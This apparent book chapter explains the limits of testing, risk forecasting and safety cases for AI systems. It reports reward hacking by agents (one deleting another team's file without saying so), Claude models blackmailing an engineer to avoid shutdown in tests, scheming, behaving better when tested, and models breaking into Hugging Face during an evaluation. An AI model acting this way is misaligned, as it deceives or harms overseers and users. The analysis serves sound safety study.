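In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt then shifted to whether people could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each output is correct.

An imperfect oracle weakens a clean result by an amount that is easy to calculate. If it catches a fraction d of failures, testers see failures at a rate of d × p, so the ceiling rises to

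p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If the oracle (the check that decides whether a test passed) misses half of all failures, an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate becomes 6 in 10,000. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, testing puts no upper bound on how often that kind occurs, however many tests the developer runs. Testing can therefore reveal causes of failure that nobody listed, but only when the oracle checks for the harm they produce.

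Reward hacking makes this problem worse. An agent reward hacks when it satisfies the checks on a task without doing what the task was for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. An oracle that measured only free space would have passed this run.

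Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, explains that testers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. He instead plants opportunities to cheat in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes d high for planted cheats, but it doesn't by itself show how many other cheats went unnoticed. However, he also tests whether instructions to the agent can prevent kinds of cheating that they don't mention.

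An agent that cheats on a test can appear to have an ability it lacks. NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed records of agents' test runs and found that some agents had solved tasks with information they would not have had in the real setting. People confirmed every case of cheating NIST reported, but the agency warned that its search tool could have missed others. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do.

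Safety assessors worry more about missing a dangerous ability than about seeing one that isn't there. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability may lack it, or the testers may have used a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. Someone who spends another month on the same model may get it to do more. Such a test sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a claim that the model is not dangerous needs an upper bound.

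### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios across 11 environments. According to Faisal, the testers run each variant of a scenario five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

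A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be due to chance, so it is useful to someone choosing between those two models for similar work. The 0.8% is a less reliable guide to how often Astra will cheat in a particular job, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from what customers ask agents to do. The average can also hide a concentrated problem. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see a rate 25 times as high.

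*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) takes its title from a quotation about these results. The inference is reasonable, but passing a low-stakes test is weaker evidence that an agent is safe than failing one is that it is unsafe. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore is a poor candidate for running a power station, but one that leaves the file alone may still cheat when a task is harder or the only honest way to finish it is much slower.

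### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of situations the system will encounter in use. Tests often violate both assumptions. Suppose the shop's staff write 100 customer requests and reword each one 100 times. They have 10,000 conversations, but if the agent treats every rewording alike, they have only 100 independent trials, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.03%. If all 100 requests represent honest customers, the test provides almost no information about how the agent handles fraud.

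The mix of situations a system faces also changes when it gets new tasks or tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the training in harmless behaviour for Anthropic's Claude 4 models had consisted of chat without tools. This had been enough while people mostly used the models to chat. But in tests where the models could act and faced a fictional ethical dilemma, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues now think that this gap in the training was largely responsible. An assessor would have learned little from a model's clean record in chat about how it would behave with access to email.

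Working in a group is another such change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

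An assessor who tested these agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat together. The runs of agents in the same network would also not be independent. Forty networks of this size contain about 10,000 agents, but if one early cheat can set off many others, an assessor may have closer to 40 independent trials than 10,000.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

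A developer can unintentionally create a mismatch by training a model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues measured this effect in experiments with Claude Sonnet 4. Their test put the model in fictional situations that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average. They then had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations and trained the model on responses that avoided the misconduct.

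| Training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None of this kind | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting | 15% |
| Examples that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | About 1% |

Separate automated audits, which put the model in situations unlike those in training, did not show an improvement to match these figures, so it would be wrong to conclude from the figures alone that the training had almost eliminated the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

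Training on a quite different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model also did better on an older version of the audit. Two models could therefore score 1% on the same test even though only one of them behaves well elsewhere. To tell them apart, an assessor has to know what the developer trained each model on, or have a second test that looks nothing like the first.

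Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This is a sensible precaution, but Kutasov and colleagues needed only to know what kind of situation the test contained to produce thousands of imitations. A developer could do the same with any test whose general design is public.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Ordinary tests record only whether each answer was good or bad, not how likely a bad answer was. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test might still comply once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those small probabilities to predict failures across many more uses than the tests covered.

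Their method starts with a sample of requests and a named behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a particular poison. For each request, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour. They can do this by asking many times, or, for one exact wording, by reading the probability directly from the model's calculations. They convert each p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p)

which spreads out the very small probabilities and rises as p rises. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest score in a sample of n requests should grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

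highest score ≈ a + b × ln n

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extends it to the number of requests expected in use, and converts the result back into a probability.

In the invented example below, the testers have measured the first three rows and forecast the other two. With this slope, a straight line in the scores means that the number of zeros in the odds halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

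| Number of requests | Chance that the worst of them elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3 (forecast) |

If the testers had sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests, they would almost certainly have seen no failures, but with 100,000 requests they should have expected several.

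Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for harmful information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. They used tests of 900 requests to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 would elicit the information, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just the worst ones. A developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release a dangerous model.

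Researchers generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make it seek power or resist being switched off. The forecasts were fairly accurate, though the model only chose between two written options and might act differently when given a real task.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of this kind, but if the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true rate could easily be 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, so the method has every problem of tests that differ from use. Real attackers, for example, study a model's refusals and change their approach. Testers also have to name the behaviour first, so the method can show that a listed failure is more common than it looked but can't find an unlisted one.

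The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests means extending the line a thousand times further again. They expect the method to work at that scale because, on a logarithmic plot, it requires only a little more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli would have objected, because they saw little reason to think that a model of software failures that is accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at extremely low ones, and no feasible experiment can settle the question. For now, the method is most useful as a warning. A forecast of failures at 100,000 requests gives a developer good reason to act before release, but a forecast of no failures at a billion needs support from other evidence.

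### What an assessor can write after a clean result

An assessor who reports that an agent was tested and found safe should also say which version and tools the testers used, where the trials came from, how many were independent, what counted as a failure, and how reliably the testers would have noticed one. Readers need these details to judge the result. The result applies only while the system and its use stay much the same.

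Testing can support a careful but quite strong claim about the refund agent. The shop tolerates wrong payments in up to 1 in 1,000 conversations, and about 3,000 representative conversations without a wrong payment would be enough to show that the agent meets this limit, whatever causes the errors. Testers can't count catastrophes this way, so they measure something that might lead to one, such as whether a model answers questions about weapons. They then have to rely on argument to link the test result to a catastrophe.

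If the shop ran a pilot and found nothing wrong, its assessor could write:

> In November's pilot, staff checked 10,000 independent conversations chosen at random from those handled by version 7 of the refund agent. Their method catches about 95% of wrong payments, and they found none. If the agent and its customers stay the same, we can say with 95% confidence that the agent makes fewer than about 3.2 wrong payments per 10,000 conversations.

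## Arguing that the total risk is acceptable

The refund agent's pilot supports only a claim about wrong payments. Before the shop can call the agent safe, someone has to argue that its total risk is acceptable, using the pilot as one piece of evidence. Engineers usually present such an argument in a safety case.

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by University of York researchers. In many dangerous industries at the time, regulators wrote design rules and companies followed them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question this approach, because it gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Britain extended safety cases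 to offshore oil and gas in 1992, four years after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

In a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise. The company's argument has to be about outcomes. Buhl and colleagues wouldn't accept "We tested the model with the best available methods" as the conclusion, because it only describes the company's process.

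### A short safety case for the refund agent

A safety case first defines the system, setting and period it covers. The top claim is what the company wants to show, and sub-claims break it into parts that evidence can support. A defeater is an objection that would make a claim fail if it were true.

The shop could limit the scope to version 7 of the agent, answering UK customers about their own orders, until the supplier changes the model or the shop gives the agent a new tool. The top claim is that the agent's total risk is acceptable.

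| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations end in a wrong payment | No wrong payments in 10,000 pilot conversations | Fraudsters hadn't discovered the agent in November |
| 2. No conversation can cost the shop more than £200 | Staff tried to exceed the cap and failed | The cap resets if the connection drops |
| 3. The agent doesn't reveal personal data | It can open only the orders of the customer who has logged in | The lookup sometimes returns another customer's order |
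| 4. The agent has no other way to cause serious harm | Three hazard analyses and two red teams found none | Anything they all missed |

The fourth sub-claim is that the assessors have identified all the hazards. Without it, the other three show only that the identified risks are low. It is also the hardest to support, because the evidence for it is that people searched and found no other hazards.

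An argument that the total risk is acceptable needs the premise that no important hazard has been missed, but writers can easily omit this premise or soften it until nobody notices it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, suggest that the results of their method could support a statement such as "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". The word "key" makes the statement sound modest, but nobody can tell whether a hazard is key before finding it. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and support it with arguments about two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. They offer the sketch as an illustration, but even a developer who completed it perfectly would still have to show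 that no other danger matters.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) requires assessors to treat a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until they resolve each defeater that affects it. If the shop finds that the order lookup does return other people's orders, it has to change the system or the argument. It can also openly accept a doubt, for instance that fraudsters may behave differently next year. The rule covers all potential defeaters, but assessors can apply it only to those that somebody has raised, so a list of defeaters can be incomplete just as a list of hazards can.

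### Three arguments about frontier models

Much of the work on AI safety cases builds on a framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2024. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't attempt it. (They add a fourth argument, that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for the model, but someone would first need a safety case for the adviser.)

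The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses the first argument. It defines a risk as unacceptable if the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. Experts decide which abilities a model would need to cause such an event, and testers show that the model lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompts and tools and for some further training, and writes a new safety case when the margin runs out. In August 2024, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, considered this kind of argument sufficient for risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time weren't capable enough to cause them.

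An inability argument can cover many failure modes that nobody has listed. If a model can't carry out any plan that takes more than an hour, it can't carry out a harmful plan that long, whatever a user types. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and it covers only abilities that someone thought to test.

A developer whose model could do serious harm can argue that monitors, filters and restricted access would prevent that harm. The strength of this argument depends on how many attempts the safeguards have to withstand. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts to steal data, each independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of catching all of 100 attempts. If staff shut the model down at the first alarm, the monitor needs to catch only one attempt, provided that the earlier ones did little damage. The developer also has to show that no attempt can bypass the monitor.

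The third argument could be the most powerful, because a model that reliably doesn't try to cause harm would behave well even in situations that nobody listed. It could still make mistakes or help a user whose purpose it misunderstood. The evidence for this argument is the weakest of the three, since it comes mostly from tests of behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, which cut the rate of scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the blackmail experiments with Claude showed how much a low rate on one test can overstate a general improvement, and a scheming model has a reason to behave well when it suspects a test.

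### Safety cases in the AI industry

In 2024, safety cases for frontier AI were mostly proposals. That November, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template as usable for some models of the time. By February 2025, AISI was promoting safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to include safety cases in theirs.

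A developer can show that a model is below every capability threshold in its framework without explaining why those thresholds are low enough. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must also justify the thresholds, so a developer couldn't pass simply by staying below thresholds it had set too high.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They object that the cyber template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. They also object that developers write the case after the model is finished. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. An AI developer that waits until release to write its case can say little more than that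 it looked for problems and didn't find any.

OpenAI has since moved towards writing the safety case earlier. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. So even in OpenAI's view, these documents don't yet establish that the total risk is acceptable.

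### Writers who already know the answer

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. BAE Systems, which prepared the safety case, had left open about 40% of the hazards it listed. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read BAE's reports.

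Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and saved the aircraft, so he was not rejecting the method. He proposed renaming it a "risk case" to remind writers to look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, had a more basic objection. In 2011 she argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and tend to explain away evidence against it. She would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, so that finding a hazard counts as success. Defenders of safety cases can't easily refute her with data, since Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work. They also report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but Leveson would expect practitioners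 to think so whether or not it was true.

A developer can appoint someone to attack its argument that the total risk is acceptable. OpenAI's guidelines include this step, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. After a training team finishes its case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk separately, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

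A dissenter inside the company needs to feel free to give an unwelcome answer. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if its account is accurate, dissent reports may be gentler than they should be. Hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee a better review, since QinetiQ was an outsider. A useful reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence, and a fee or a job that doesn't depend on agreeing.

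### The chance that the argument is wrong

Good reviewers miss flaws too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how this affects very low estimates of risk. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. The argument provides only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

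Suppose a safety case puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the probability of a catastrophe is 1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the safety case. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would barely change if the developer added safeguards that cut the first figure to 1 in a billion.

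An argument can be unsound because its writers missed a hazard or misjudged one they listed, so the second term includes the risk from both kinds of hazard.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A). A flawed argument offers no reassurance, so a reasonable starting point is the probability a well-informed person would have assigned without it. People who see no realistic way for a model to cause a catastrophe will choose a tiny number, and people who think advanced AI is dangerous by default will choose a large one. The table gives the total risk when the estimate in the safety case is 1 in a million.

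| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if a flaw means a 1 in 100 risk | Total if a flaw means a 1 in 10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

The headline figure is nearly right only in the bottom right-hand corner, where the developer has an unusually reliable argument and good reason to think that the model would be fairly harmless even if the argument failed.

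Ord and colleagues used retraction rates as evidence of how often arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A 1% chance of a serious flaw therefore looks optimistic for an AI safety case, which relies on methods only a few years old. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a flaw. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false.

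"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model of the explosion left out reactions involving one form of lithium. An AI developer could make a theory error by wrongly assuming that AI systems show their full ability in tests. It could make a model error by leaving a way for attackers to obtain the AI system out of its risk model, or a calculation error through a bug in the program that scores the tests.

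Physicists had also calculated the chance that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would create a form of matter that destroyed the Earth. They put it below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Nobody could have observed anything else, so survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected calculation gave a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The original conclusion held up despite the flaw, which shows that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, can be far below 100%.

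An error could make the true risk lower or higher than the estimate, but a risk estimated at 1 in a billion can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal paper, reports an extreme case in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at another collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With an estimate that small, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the physicist was mistaken.

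Critics worry that by this reasoning no action would be acceptable, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. People disagree about whether frontier AI is like the pencil, but most of the worrying scenarios at least describe a mechanism, such as a model giving expert help to someone who wants to start a pandemic.

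A second argument can reduce the risk that remains if the first one fails. For the black holes, physicists offered three arguments, based on evaporation, electric charge, and the survival of dense stars that dangerous black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed. If two arguments each have an independent 1% chance of being flawed, both fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the second term in the example falls to 1 in a million. But if the second argument is flawed in half the cases where the first is, the term falls only to 1 in 20,000. A developer that argues both that its model can't do harm and that the model wouldn't attempt it may be relying on the same tests for both arguments, so a flaw in those tests could undermine both.

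### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Someone still has to decide how much total risk is acceptable. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule for aircraft, which requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight-hours.

The rule's origin shows that the limit on each hazard depends on how many hazards regulators assume there are. Serious accidents had been occurring about once per million flight-hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should have no more than one such system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed a round number of 100 failure conditions that could cause one, and allowed each a hundredth of the total risk. If a design has another 100 that nobody listed, each equally likely, the total risk is twice what regulators intended. Airlines fly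 tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators would eventually see the difference in the accident record. Frontier AI developers can't check their estimates of catastrophic risk this way.

American regulators don't apply the one-in-a-billion figure to software errors, because they don't think anyone can estimate the probability of such errors well enough. Instead, they require stricter development procedures for more critical software. So even in aviation, part of the argument for safety is a claim about the development process.

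Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets targets for the total risk from a site. A new nuclear plant should expose no one living nearby to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The operator must also make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

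Feakins and colleagues recommend this last principle for AI. They point out that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, multiplying probability by severity makes even a tiny chance of it infinitely bad, and the calculation no longer helps anyone decide. Asking what is reasonably practicable avoids this problem. But in nuclear power, the principle works alongside limits set by a regulator. A developer that applied it with no upper limit on risk could accept a large risk just because the next safeguard was expensive.

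The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the same as the stricter British target for accidents that kill 100 or more. An AI safety case with a 1% chance of being flawed can meet that limit only if the yearly risk of a catastrophe, given a flaw, is below 1 in 100,000. A developer would need separate evidence for that figure, such as a safeguard that works even when the main argument is wrong.

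### How well nuclear risk estimates have done

Nuclear engineers have the longest experience of estimating the probability of disasters that have not happened yet. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the study's public summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

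The commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. Data were scarce, and the study's team had trouble putting numbers on human error and on single causes that disable several safeguards at once. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

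Since then the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and the Fukushima accident in 2011 have destroyed or badly damaged four more reactor cores, three of them at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years altogether. At the study's rate, one core accident would be typical, and there have been three, involving five reactors. (Counts that include small and experimental reactors are higher.)

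This comparison is weaker evidence against WASH-1400 than it seems. If accidents happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, independently of each other, there would be an 8% chance of three or more by now. The study also analysed only two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and at the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was 22%. After half a century, we still can't tell from the record whether the estimate was wrong for the reactors it covered.

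Fukushima is clearer evidence of a flaw in the method. One tsunami flooded the backup power supplies, and three reactors melted down within days. Multiplying the three probabilities, as if the meltdowns were independent, would have made this seem practically impossible. Analysts usually studied one reactor at a time, which made such a shared cause easy to miss.

Defenders say the method is valuable mainly for finding a plant's weakest points, rather than for estimating the total risk. Its ranking of those points may be right even if every probability is several times too low. In the early 1970s, American regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks, but WASH-1400 found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. Both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency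 cooling. The critics' strongest evidence concerns the estimate of total risk, which the public heard about through the comparison with meteorites.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

SaferAI, the organisation that scored the companies' safety frameworks, wants AI developers to start estimating risk in a similar way. Murray and colleagues object that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and never estimate the harm that would follow. Their method begins with a scenario, such as criminals using ransomware to extort money, and estimates the yearly damage as

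attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI lets each group make 30 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $120 million a year.

Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimate how the quantities would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They give each estimate as a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from the ranges to show how uncertain the result is.

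*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time appeared to increase the risk, so a developer would have struggled to argue that its model was incapable of helping attackers. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario. They disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. For wider coverage, the study also used language models in place of experts. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of the total risk were lower and more certain. This is worrying because a developer could get a more comforting answer by replacing its experts with a model.

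The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree. Two experts who disagree about whether AI will "significantly" increase the damage may only be using the word differently. But if one of them predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays flat for two years, everyone can see that the prediction failed.

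Some results are also more reliable than the estimates used to calculate them. In the invented example, AI multiplies the damage by 2.4. If there are really 1,000 groups instead of 100, the totals with and without AI are both ten times too low, but the ratio is still 2.4. A developer could reasonably use the model to decide whether to spend money on preventing extra attempts or on making them fail, even with little idea of the total damage.

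Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) proposed coarser estimates. They place severity in one of six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood in broad bands. They multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous ability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. Bands suit what they call "novel or low-probability, high-impact events where historical data is scarce" (quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). Bands make the uncertainty in each estimate visible, but that uncertainty grows quickly when the estimates are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product could be uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

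None of this establishes the total risk by itself. Murray and colleagues say they designed their method to map all possible scenarios, but they later accept that the range of risks is too large for anyone to model completely. They choose representative scenarios and don't claim that the method works for harms that build up gradually, such as disruption to jobs. A sum over nine scenarios estimates only the risk from those scenarios. MIRI's reviewers would like developers to publish such an estimate, and it would be informative if it came with ranges, reasons, and a separate allowance for whatever the scenarios left out. Publishing the number in a press release without these could lead readers to mistake it for the total risk.

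### What a proof would add

Testers check a sample of inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody has thought of. The shop's payment system is a short program, and an engineer could prove that it never sends more than £200 in one conversation, whatever the agent requests. If a computer checks the proof, calculation errors become very unlikely.

Theory and model errors remain possible. The proof assumes that the shop is running the same program the engineer analysed, that the hardware works, and that the system always knows which conversation a payment belongs to. It also assumes that a limit of £200 per conversation is the right one, but a fraudster who opens 50 conversations can take £10,000 without exceeding that limit.

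David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers seek mathematical guarantees of safety for advanced AI. Developers would need a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a way to verify that the AI's behaviour satisfies it. Feakins and colleagues doubt that such methods can work for large general-purpose models, since engineers have long found them hard to use on much simpler software. However, AI systems may eventually do most of the work of writing proofs, and developers can already aim for a smaller guarantee about the software that surrounds the model and limits what it can do. To prove that a general-purpose model causes no serious harm, somebody would first have to define serious harm mathematically and describe the people and institutions the model affects, and the proof would not cover any hazard the definition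 left out.

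## How unlisted failures came to light in 2026

A developer usually learns that its list of possible failures was incomplete when an unlisted one happens. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of several such failures. Outsiders can use them to compare what each company's rules covered with what its models did, and to see who noticed each failure and how long that took.

An unlisted failure is unknown if nobody could have described it beforehand, and neglected if somebody had described or seen it and the people responsible didn't act. If the failures of 2026 were unknown, better risk management wouldn't have caught them, and critics such as Howell are right to doubt the method. If they were neglected, the companies could have prevented them with methods they already had.

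### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into its systems during a risk assessment, in which OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release for models that reached the "High" capability threshold, and required them during development only for models that reached the next threshold, "Critical". For cybersecurity, Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test, as High. The model that did most of the damage was a research model of similar size that the company never meant to release.

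OpenAI isolated the test from the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had left off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It also wasn't running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on this test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated those systems on major training runs and on models its staff used, which it considered riskier. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that OpenAI had underestimated the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

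This plan was circular because OpenAI chose the test's safeguards as if it already knew how dangerous the models were, which was what the test was meant to find out. The shop would make the same mistake if it switched off the £200 cap to see how large a payment customers could talk the refund agent into, but left the agent connected to the real bank account.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

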